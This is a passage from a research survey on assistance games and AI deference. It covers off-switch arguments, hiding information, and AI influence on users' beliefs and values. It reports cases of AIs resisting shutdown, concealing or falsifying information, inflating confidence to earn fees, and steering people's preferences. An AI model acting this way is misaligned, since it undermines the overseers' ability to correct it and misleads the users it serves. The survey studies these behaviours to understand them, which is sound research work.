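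One objection to the idea that uncertainty about values makes an AI defer is the problem of fully updated deference, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that considers only three possibilities: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI correctly concludes that people don't want blue paperclips. If it couldn't learn any more, it might do best to let the programmer switch it off. But it expects a better result from staying on, finding out which of the other two people want, and making that. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off from the start.

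Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, replies in the post that an AI would become certain of something so wrong only if its prior had ruled out everything else, and that a sensible prior starts out broad. He adds that "keep watching" is also an action, so if it might do any harm, the AI should propose it and let the person object. He also argues that even if the prior leaves out the person's true values, it may include values so close that acting on them gives the person 99.9% of what they could have had, which would probably be far more than they could achieve alone.

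Yudkowsky answers that the AI can act without being certain. It stops looking for evidence when more evidence isn't worth the effort, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that average to be disastrous under any learning rule anyone can currently write down. An AI with a perfect rule wouldn't need correcting, but it still wouldn't accept correction.

The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Results on inverse reinforcement learning suggest that it could. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that watching the person for longer may not correct a wrong assumption about their mistakes. Skalse and Abate's results imply that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee Russell's 99.9%. Russell's point about proposing to keep watching also depends on the person being reliable. In the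 example, asking permission to investigate would reduce the value of investigating from 1.6 to 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, so the AI wouldn't ask.

Russell's side has a stronger case while the AI is still learning and the possible values it is considering include some close to the person's own. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions even this, because an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems in practice usually act as if their goals were settled. It also mentions a rival view, that rewarding deference in training could make it stable without uncertainty about values.

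### Is partial deference enough?

A more modest defence is that an AI can be safe without deferring every time. The post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* tests this by relaxing the off-switch game's assumptions one by one. An AI is "corrigible" here if it gives the person a chance to shut it down and complies if they do.

First, the post extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The AI proposes the first action and the person tells it to shut down. The AI learns that this action is bad, but 99 rounds remain, so it stays on and proposes the other. Giving the person a third response, "wait", solves this problem. If they shut the AI down instead of telling it to wait, it can infer that it has nothing better to offer.

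People also find longer plans harder to judge, so they make more mistakes and the AI has more reason to ignore what they say. Asking about one small step at a time reduces the mistakes but takes more of the person's time, and few people would want a household AI that asked permission before picking up each mug. In the example with 95% confidence, asking even a perfectly rational person is worthwhile only if the burden of asking is less than 0.2.

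According to the post, these AIs still fail fairly safely, because they tend to pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. That is reassuring if their uncertainty is realistic, but Carey's faulty AI would carry out the plan anyway.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant to U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may have good reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person.

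In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
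|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an overall average of 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. Running legacy code loses at most 1, so it isn't worth asking someone who doesn't know the code type.

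Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make every decision without any loss. It would be natural to expect that telling the person more always makes the AI defer more, but this is false. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code, the values are:

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
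| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If they see the whole number, the AI should ask only when the code is type B, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Being asked then tells the person that the code is type B, so they know to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on the other two. If the AI asked about both types, being asked wouldn't tell the person which type the code is. Showing the person more can make the AI ask less often even if the person doesn't draw any conclusion from being asked.

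Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games where an AI that always defers will almost never defer once it has one extra message to send. But if the AI can tell the person everything it knows, it can always defer without loss. In the file example, an AI that reported the code type could leave the decision to the person, and the average payoff would be 2.

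An AI that acts alone in these games is doing what is best for the person. But someone who can't see what the AI sees may not be able to tell it apart from an AI that acts alone because its model is wrong. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) makes deference a separate goal instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. His AI has five objectives in strict order of priority, including deference, keeping the switch available and telling the truth, with the task itself last. He proves that such an AI defers in a single round of the partially observable game, and extends the guarantee to longer tasks. In the file example, always deferring would lower the average utility by 0.75 if the AI couldn't report what it had seen.

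### When the person overrides because they see the world differently

A person may share the AI's goals and still override it because they are wrong about what will happen. *Multi-View Decision Processes*, by Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, studies a person and an AI that have the same reward but different beliefs about the dynamics. The paper assumes that the AI's beliefs are correct. The AI commits to a policy, and the person then responds in the way that looks best to them, which can include overriding the AI at some penalty.

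Suppose a driver overestimates the risk of accidents in faster lanes, and overriding the car costs 1.

| Lane | True value | Value the driver expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
| Middle | 8 | 4.5 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 |

A car that assumes the driver shares its beliefs takes the fast lane. The driver expects only 2 from this, compared with 5 − 1 = 4 from moving to the slow lane, so they override and the pair gets 4, less than the 5 the driver would have got by driving alone. A car that knows what the driver believes takes the middle lane. The driver expects 4.5, does not override, and gets 8.

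Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a motorway and of a task of finding food and maintaining a shelter. An AI that knew the person's beliefs did considerably better than one that assumed those beliefs were correct. When the penalty for overriding the AI was small, the AI that made this assumption did worse than the person would have done with full control. Results improved as the penalty increased, because people overrode the AI less often. In the lane example, a penalty of 4 would make the driver accept the fast lane.

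The paper also proves that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, an AI that wrongly assumes shared beliefs loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. At the γ = 0.95 used in the simulations, the multiplier is 760, while the total reward can't exceed 20. The bound is therefore informative only if the two sets of beliefs are almost identical.

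A car that treated the driver's override as evidence about values, as the AI does in the off-switch game, would wrongly conclude that the driver liked slow lanes. But attributing overrides to the driver's false beliefs is also dangerous. The car in this example leaves the override working and drives so that the driver never uses it, which is good for the driver only because the car is right about the risk. If the driver were right instead, the car would make the same calculation and still choose a lane that the driver would only just tolerate.

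## What if the AI can change the person's beliefs or values?

If a driver overestimates the risk in the fast lane, the car can plan around that belief or try to change it, for example by telling the driver how rarely such cars crash. An AI that models a person's mind has a rule for how their beliefs respond to what they see. Some of what they see is the AI's own behaviour, so the AI can use the rule to look for behaviour that would produce a particular belief.

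In an assistance game, θ never changes, so the AI gains from changing a belief only if the person's later choices then serve θ better. An AI rewarded for the person's satisfaction has another reason to influence them, because it can raise their satisfaction by changing their standards. Suppose the ladder is gone for good, and an owner who cares about quality has to drink poor tea, which is worth 2 a day to them. Someone who doesn't care about quality would get 5 a day from the same tea. The AI can spend one day making no tea and talking the owner out of caring.

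Over ten days, making tea every day earns a total rating of 10 × 2 = 20, while persuading the owner first earns 9 × 5 = 45. Yet ten cups are better than nine by either standard. An owner who cares would rate ten cups at 20 and nine at 18, and an owner who doesn't would rate them at 50 and 45. Persuasion scores higher only because the AI adds up ratings that the owner gave by different standards.

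### Explaining itself to the person

Changing a person's beliefs can also help them, especially if they have misunderstood the AI. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a game in which a person commanded three robot scouts crossing an unknown map. The four competing goals were saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting gold. The researchers told each person, but not the scouts, how much each goal mattered as a percentage. In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the person accepted or rejected it.

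The scouts interpret these answers pragmatically. They calculate how each possible set of answers would change their estimate of the person's values, and assume the person picked the set that would bring that estimate closest to the truth. They also choose their proposals partly to inform the person, so they propose the best routes by their current estimate. For example, if all three routes ignore the devices, the person can see that the scouts undervalue the devices. Asking about the route they are least sure of might teach the scouts more, but it could make them look unreliable and hide what they have already learned.

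The analysis covered 135 students in three equal groups. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a short reason for each, such as the time the route saved. The third saw a fuller explanation that included what would be lost by taking the route and how the scouts' estimate was changing.

The rank correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true values was about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with short explanations and 0.5 with full explanations, though the difference between short and full explanations was not significant. Without ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that the scouts ordered 75% of pairs of goals correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations helped the scouts learn by helping people give better answers.

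People also used sliders to estimate what the scouts thought mattered. After about 15 rounds of watching the scouts, those who saw only the proposals were no more accurate than at the start. In the second half of the game, people with full explanations were the most accurate. Trust in the scouts didn't differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination whatever the person said.

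All three groups had the same pragmatic scouts, so the study doesn't show whether pragmatic reading helped. It also tested only values the researchers had assigned. The system chose the form of its explanations partly by how satisfied the person was with earlier ones. The content still came from the scouts' real estimates, but an AI that also chose the content by satisfaction would have a reason to tell people what they liked to hear.

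An AI can also look for particular mistakes in a person's beliefs about what the AI knows. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught an AI a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red in one and blue in the other. A teacher with this rule in mind may keep placing red and blue cards without ruling out a rule about shapes. The AI keeps several models of the teacher, some with biases about what it has learned and some without, and raises the probability of those that predict which cards the teacher chooses. If it infers that the teacher overestimates what it has learned, it tells the teacher which rule they seem to be teaching and which other rule is still possible.

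In a study with 30 participants, this feedback made the cards people placed significantly more informative than they were for an AI with no model of the teacher's beliefs. Both AIs could make two statements at a time, so neither had the advantage of saying more. Li and colleagues' AI assumed that the person already knew what it believed, whereas this one checks whether they do and corrects them if they don't.

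### Hiding information from someone whose goals you share

An AI trained on the ratings of people who see only part of its behaviour may learn to hide its errors. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that an AI that shares the person's reward can have an incentive to reveal them. In their example, an AI installs software on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it gives an average reward of −0.5, so the person doesn't run it. If the AI switches logging on, the person runs it only when the installation has worked, which raises the average reward from 0 to 0.5.

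An AI that shares the person's reward can still have reasons to hide things from them. Emmons and colleagues define interference as choosing an action that gives the person less information when another action would give them more and otherwise have the same effects. They find three reasons for an AI to do this.

The AI may hide information because it knows something that it can't tell the person. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the AI knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. If it can't send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that the person can install any version they see. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason for hiding information disappears if the AI knows nothing the person doesn't, or if it can freely tell them everything it knows. In practice, explanations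 take time and people misunderstand them.

The AI may also have reason to find out what the person prefers. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers, both built for ordinary processing, and the AI will later choose between one of these and one built for graphics. The AI can make one of today's computers look like a graphics machine and see which the person picks. This is useful to the AI only because the person chooses whatever looks best at the time. If the person can tell the AI what they prefer, and the AI can tell them what it knows, this deception is unnecessary.

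A third reason is that the person makes mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the right setting, and a long manual also gives its exact value. Someone who reads the summary expects the right setting to be worth 4. With β = 1, they choose it 98% of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. Someone who reads the manual chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the right setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86. The gain from hiding the manual is small, and it depends on people being careless when little is at stake.

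How much an AI should hide depends on how well the person chooses. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice between five products, each worth the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one number for each product, the AI sees the other number for some of them, and the AI can hide products but can't send messages. If the AI sees its number for two products and hides those that look worst to it, the average payoffs at the two extremes of rationality are:

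| Products hidden | Person who chooses at random | Person who always picks the best they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The AI should hide only one product from a careful chooser, because hiding more wastes what the person knows. If the person chooses at random, the AI does best to hide all but one product and so make the choice itself. An AI that underestimated the person's judgement would therefore take too many decisions away from them.

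A person who knows the AI's policy can account for what it hides. The hiding may leave them less certain, but it won't make their beliefs systematically wrong. It can even inform them, because if they know why versions are missing from the list, they can tell which ones are compatible. But few users know their assistant's policy in any detail, and a person who takes a false description of a computer at face value believes something untrue.

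### Whose values should count?

In Emmons and colleagues' model, the AI can change what a person believes but not what they value. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change too. The next θ depends on the current one and on the AI's action. Here θ covers everything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including moods and beliefs as well as preferences. The AI's designers have to decide which θ to use when evaluating each step.

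Judging each outcome by the person's values at the time can give the AI an incentive to change those values, though it seems natural because the person is the one living through it. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want to. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth 100, so an AI that maximises the total and plans at least three steps ahead turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective.

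Judging everything by the person's final values makes the problem worse, because the AI can ignore any earlier objection. It has a reason to change Bob even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard RLHF. There, people judge a language model's answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters or misleads them can earn a higher rating.

Serving the person's initial values seems safer, because the AI gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by, but it can lock the person in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his values, it will keep showing them to him and will draw him back if he starts to lose interest. An AI that serves initial values can also still change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. The AI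 serves his original ambition by encouraging him to become a poet and keeping him at it, although he now rates every step at −10.

Designers could instead pick one set of values as the right one. Evans and colleagues did this when they treated a person's values as what the person would choose without temptation. That requires a moral judgement, and Derek's case shows that the AI might still change the person in pursuit of the chosen values. Designers could also use the values the person would have had without the AI, but then the AI would not help the person improve on those values.

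Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably help either. An AI that plans only a few steps ahead can't carry out slow forms of persuasion, and has less time to benefit from quick ones. But it also ignores the harmful effects that influence has later. For example, clickbait raises a user's engagement now but lowers their trust later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further may not.

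Carroll and colleagues propose a test that avoids choosing between versions of the person. A policy π passes if every version the person could become would rate it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing:

E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) | π] ≥ E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) | do nothing], for every θ

Among the policies that pass the test, the AI picks one for which no other passing policy is better for some versions of the person and at least as good for the rest. If the tea drinker can't make their own tea, making tea every day and persuading them first both pass. Every version of the tea drinker prefers the ten cups they get from the first policy to the nine they get from the second, so the AI makes tea every day and doesn't try to change their taste. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

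This protection rules out a lot of possible help, because the rule rejects a policy if even one reachable version of the person dislikes it, however strange that version is. The test also needs a clear definition of "do nothing", which is hard to find for a recommender system that has to show something. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every version of the person and how each arises, and they use invented examples rather than data on how people change.

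### One mechanism for good and bad influence

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose that an AI should deliberately manage the person's state of mind. They divide the state into the visible task, e, and a hidden part, p, which includes the person's trust, comfort and expectations. The AI estimates p from signs such as facial expressions and posture, and its reward has two parts:

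R(e, p, a) = ⟨R_task(e, a), R_satisfaction(e, p, a)⟩

For example, a robot might slow down after startling someone, giving up some of the first part to gain more of the second.

Tsoi and colleagues call the main danger "influential inseparability". To repair trust, the AI needs to predict how each action would change p, but it could use the same predictions to win trust it doesn't deserve. Only the reward can favour one use over the other, and the proposed reward may not. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that R_satisfaction could reward accurate expectations, high trust or pleasant surprise, depending on the task. An AI rewarded for accurate expectations has a reason to admit its faults, but one rewarded for trust has a reason to hide them, and one rewarded for surprise could talk down its abilities before each task.

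They argue that leaving these effects out of the model would not prevent them, because an AI's behaviour changes people's minds anyway. Once the effects are in the model, designers can restrict them, for example by limiting how fast the AI may change someone's trust. But such a limit would also slow honest corrections. For example, if a person badly overtrusts a robot that is about to fail, their trust should drop quickly.

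The evidence so far shows only that robots affect what people think of them. Researchers had students drive a four-legged robot around obstacles, telling them to do it either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instruction rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instruction at 0.69. No AI planned the driving, and Tsoi and colleagues have not yet built the safeguards.

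### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also influence people on purpose to make their feedback easier to interpret. Most work on RLHF assumes that people judge clips by summed reward, and some researchers have proposed other models that describe people's choices better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead try to make people choose the way a preference model assumes. They want to change how people turn their values into answers without changing the values themselves.

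The researchers used a delivery game like the one in Knox and colleagues' earlier study and tried to get people to judge clips by either summed reward or regret. Some people saw the score next to each clip, which would be impossible in practice because it requires knowing the true reward. Others learned to calculate the score, and some of these then judged clips from a different game. A final set had no training but were asked either which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage summed reward, or which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage regret. Control groups answered a neutral question.

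| Method | Target score | People in the target and control groups | Choices moved significantly towards the target | Learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Summed reward | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the score | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, less often |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
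| Training, different game | Summed reward | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | 9 and 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | No | Yes |

Training people to use regret didn't carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people, who did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already matched regret more closely than trained people's choices matched summed reward.

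Changing the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and not always the intended ones. In a version of the game with random tunnels, where a good decision can turn out badly, the researchers wrote one question to make people take the clip's outcome into account. It instead moved them significantly towards judging by regret, which ignores luck.

An answer that fits the model is useful only if the AI interprets it with the same model. Someone trained to use summed reward should prefer Knox and colleagues' clip of a car about to hit a wall over the one where the car swerves. An AI that read this answer as a judgement of the driving would wrongly infer that swerving is worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer. Answers based on summed reward show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret show that buying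 the ticket was a mistake.

The experiments can't rule out that the training changed people's values. The researchers set the game's rewards for everyone, so the game didn't involve anyone's own values. Someone who spends hours judging essays or medical advice by a prescribed standard might come to care about different things.

### Telling calibration from manipulation

Researchers can check a person's beliefs about an AI against what it does. If developers show people representative samples of the AI's behaviour, as Dandekar and colleagues recommend, they could also ask people to predict what it will do on new tasks, both before and after they see the samples. Representative samples should make the predictions more accurate, whether they raise or lower the person's opinion of the AI. Someone other than the AI should choose the samples, since an AI rewarded for being trusted could select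 only its best behaviour. Even representative samples could make people who give training feedback too pessimistic, since the AI may behave better after that training.

An AI's statements about itself allow a similar check. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies an AI that earns a fee when a user delegates a task to it and can misreport how confident it is. Honest errors should fall in both directions, but a language model in this role mostly misreported in one direction. Where the theory predicts that the AI will always inflate its confidence, the model did so with an average probability of 0.72. It fell short of the prediction because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate and how secure its reputation would be, and so underestimated the gain from exaggerating. The shortfall is therefore not a sign of honesty.

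Measuring how much a conversation changes someone's beliefs is not enough to identify manipulation, because a good explanation changes them too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a person towards an aim they can't see. It uses the size of the belief change to test whether an interface that reveals the AI's tactics can protect people. If the change disappears once people see the tactics, it probably depended on concealment.

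Emmons and colleagues also suggest telling users when an AI is limiting what they see and letting them override it. In their examples, removing incompatible versions from a list and offering a summary in place of a manual would work just as well if the person knew about it. The false description of a computer would no longer work, because someone who knows that both machines are the same kind will choose between them on other grounds.

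When an AI changes a person's values, it matters whether the person finds out before or after the change. Once the AI has talked the tea drinker out of caring about quality, they may be happy with the change even when told exactly what the AI did and why. Their approval would mean more if the AI had asked for it before starting.

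## Do these methods work beyond small examples?

Most of the simulations so far involve a few recipes, a small grid or a single choice, because researchers can solve those problems exactly. A household AI would have to consider far more things a person might want, over many more steps.

### Why exact solutions grow so fast

In an assistance game, the AI has to plan for every belief it might come to hold about θ. With 10 possible goals, there would be 92,378 such beliefs even if the AI used only probabilities that are multiples of 0.1. With 20 goals, there would be about 20 million.

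The original reduction to a POMDP also scales badly, because its imaginary coordinator has to choose a rule that gives the person an action for every possible goal. With 5 actions and 10 goals, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 such rules. If the AI also has 5 actions, the coordinator has nearly 49 million options at each step, and every extra goal multiplies that number by five.

Malik and colleagues removed the rules from the search. Their method considers one plan for the AI at a time, such as preparing meat now and responding in a particular way to each possible action by the person. The person knows their own goal, so for each goal the algorithm can calculate the value of each action under that plan and keep only the best. With 10 goals and 5 actions, it computes 50 values for each plan instead of comparing 9.8 million rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal.

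They timed both methods on the cooking game with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Original reduction | Best-response method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the original method found no solution in two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also combined their idea with approximate methods that sample possible futures instead of considering them all, and solved one problem with about 10¹⁰ states.

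Long tasks are still hard because the number of possible plans for the AI grows very quickly. If the person and the AI each have 5 actions to choose from, an AI that acts twice has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible plans, since each plan needs a first action and a response to each of the person's actions. An AI that acts three times has 5³¹, or about 5 × 10²¹. The algorithm can discard most of these plans as it runs, but Malik and colleagues could solve tasks longer than two steps only approximately, so they kept every task in their 12-person pilot study to two steps. Even on these short tasks, the pragmatic robot succeeded significantly more often than the literal one only when there were five recipes. The method also needs a list of every goal the person might have.

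### Building a house without seeing the plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) gave up exact solutions and moved from fewer than 20 possible goals to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an AI build a house together on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the house closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point if it takes the house further from it.

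The researchers first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error without planning ahead. It could build a house when it knew the blueprint but barely helped when it didn't. Early in training, nearly every block it placed was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. To give it a clearer signal, the researchers rewarded it only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the AI might get more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

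AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the rewards and what will happen after each move. An assistant knows neither, since both depend on the person, so AssistanceZero's network learns to predict them. From everything that has happened so far, it estimates four things:

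- which action the AI should take
- how much reward will follow
- which block belongs at each location
- what the person will do next.

The search tries an action for the AI, draws a likely response from the predictions about the person, and calculates the expected reward from the predicted blueprint. For example, if there is a 70% chance that a brick belongs in an empty location, placing one has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. The search repeats this for many sequences of actions. Training then adjusts the network to choose the actions the search favoured and to predict more accurately what the person wanted and did.

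The blueprint prediction consists of separate probabilities for each location, so it needs 11,000 numbers instead of one for every possible house. This works well because the reward is a sum over blocks. It would work less well if the person's preferences about different blocks depended on each other, for example if they would accept brick or wood but not a mixture.

The next table gives averages over 1,000 houses that the AI had not seen in training, with a simulated person.

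| Assistant | House finished | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO after extensive tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computing time during the game.

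### Which model of the person to train with

The AI trains with a simulated person, so the simulation has to resemble real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared three kinds of model. Models trained to maximise the reward, including one close to Boltzmann-rational, predicted people's actions badly and built the whole house in ten minutes, while real people built 80% of it in that time. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions best, but small errors accumulated and the best of them built only 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning built 75% and predicted actions almost as well as the imitation models.

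The choice of human model also affected how well the assistants helped. When the researchers paired them with other simulated people, assistants trained with the reward-maximising models helped least, and those trained with the combined models generally helped most. The standard assumption about human choice therefore made the AI a worse assistant in this task, which is consistent with the earlier results on misspecified models.

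In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an AI trained to imitate an expert human helper, and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating AI and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero removed similar wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

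The imitating AI was a fairly weak competitor because it learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. The researchers didn't include an assistant trained by full RLHF, which they considered difficult to apply here because a single move is hard to judge in isolation. The study is still good evidence that assistance games can handle a very large number of goals with real people. It is weaker evidence about learning values, because each participant had a complete and unchanging blueprint, and the researchers could train on a collection of real houses, while nobody has a similar collection of complete human values.

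### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee about how close it gets to the best possible assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do give one, for their repeated game, in which the person and the AI each take one action per round. Over T rounds, the shortfall in their guarantee is

(1 − 1/e) · max Σₜ r(πᴾ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(aᴾₜ, aᴬₜ; θₜ)

where θₜ is the person's preference in round t and the maximum is over every pair of fixed policies. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions each, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, such pairs.

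Like Malik and colleagues' method, this one first assumes that the person responds as well as possible to each of the AI's policies, so the search covers only those policies. Each policy is like a menu that pairs each of the person's actions with a response from the AI. For any preference, the menu is worth as much as its best pair. Adding a pair worth 0.8 to a menu whose best pair is worth 0.6 gains 0.2, while adding it to an empty menu gains 0.8. Efficient algorithms can reach about 63% of the maximum for functions with such diminishing returns, which is where the factor 1 − 1/e comes from.

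To coordinate, the person runs the algorithm for both players and follows their half of its plan, using a version that rarely changes the plan. The AI doesn't know the plan. It learns separately which response works best after each action the person can take, using a method that adapts quickly when the plan changes. The researchers prove that the shortfall then grows no faster than

m^(5/4) · n^(3/4) · T^(3/4) · log(nT) + m · n · √T

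apart from a constant factor, where m and n are the numbers of actions for the person and the AI.

This is an important theoretical result, but the bound is very loose for a household. If the constant were 1 and each player had five actions, the bound would not guarantee any reward until about two trillion rounds had passed. Even if the players agreed beforehand on a code for announcing changes of plan, the guarantee would still require a few hundred million rounds. Actual performance could be much better, since these are worst-case figures.

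The person's preference can change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the players can achieve if later preferences depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the AI influenced what the person wanted. The game also leaves out tasks where one preference lasts through a long series of actions, which the researchers suggest for future work.

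### Language models as assistants

People mostly ask AI systems for things in words, and nobody can list every possible request. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants with a large collection of task descriptions, a language model that plays the user, and another that judges whether the assistant completed the task. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build an assistance game from similar parts but use it without further training. Their system, REVOIR, works as follows:

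1. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants, and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It proposes possible questions and simulates how a user with each of these wants would answer.
3. It estimates how much better its response would be after each answer, and subtracts the burden on the user of reading and replying.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting at once.

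The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences like non-dairy milk. Using Llama-3.1-70B and examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A version of the model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

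REVOIR also adapted to users who could correct a wrong answer. In a question-answering test with a smaller Llama model, it asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification at reasoning settings above low, and its answers didn't consistently improve with more reasoning. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to work out its answer rather than to check whether the request was clear.

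Language models simulated all the users in these tests. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may undervalue a question that helps only in combination with another.

Some users don't have a settled goal for the AI to find. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language and revises it as the conversation develops. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains models to help users work out what they want, and reports that the benefits held with real users. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant, without inferring goals, to fill in predictable text and leave design decisions to the programmer. This avoids many of the problems with inferring θ, but such an assistant can't help much when the person's next step is unusual.

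### When the user is mistaken

An assistant that understands a request perfectly can still fail if the user has misdiagnosed the problem. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer whose code can't find a package. The programmer asks the AI to reinstall it, but that wouldn't help, because the package is already installed and the code is running in the wrong environment.

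BASIS contains 390 such cases about software, teaching, culture and personal preferences. The researchers tested each model in two ways. In one, they used separate requests to ask it to identify the user's belief, to describe the user, and simply to help. In the other, they used a single request that it infer the user's belief and background and use them in its solution. A language model marked the answers against checklists written for each case. The table gives the average percentage of checklist points earned, with the four subjects weighted equally.

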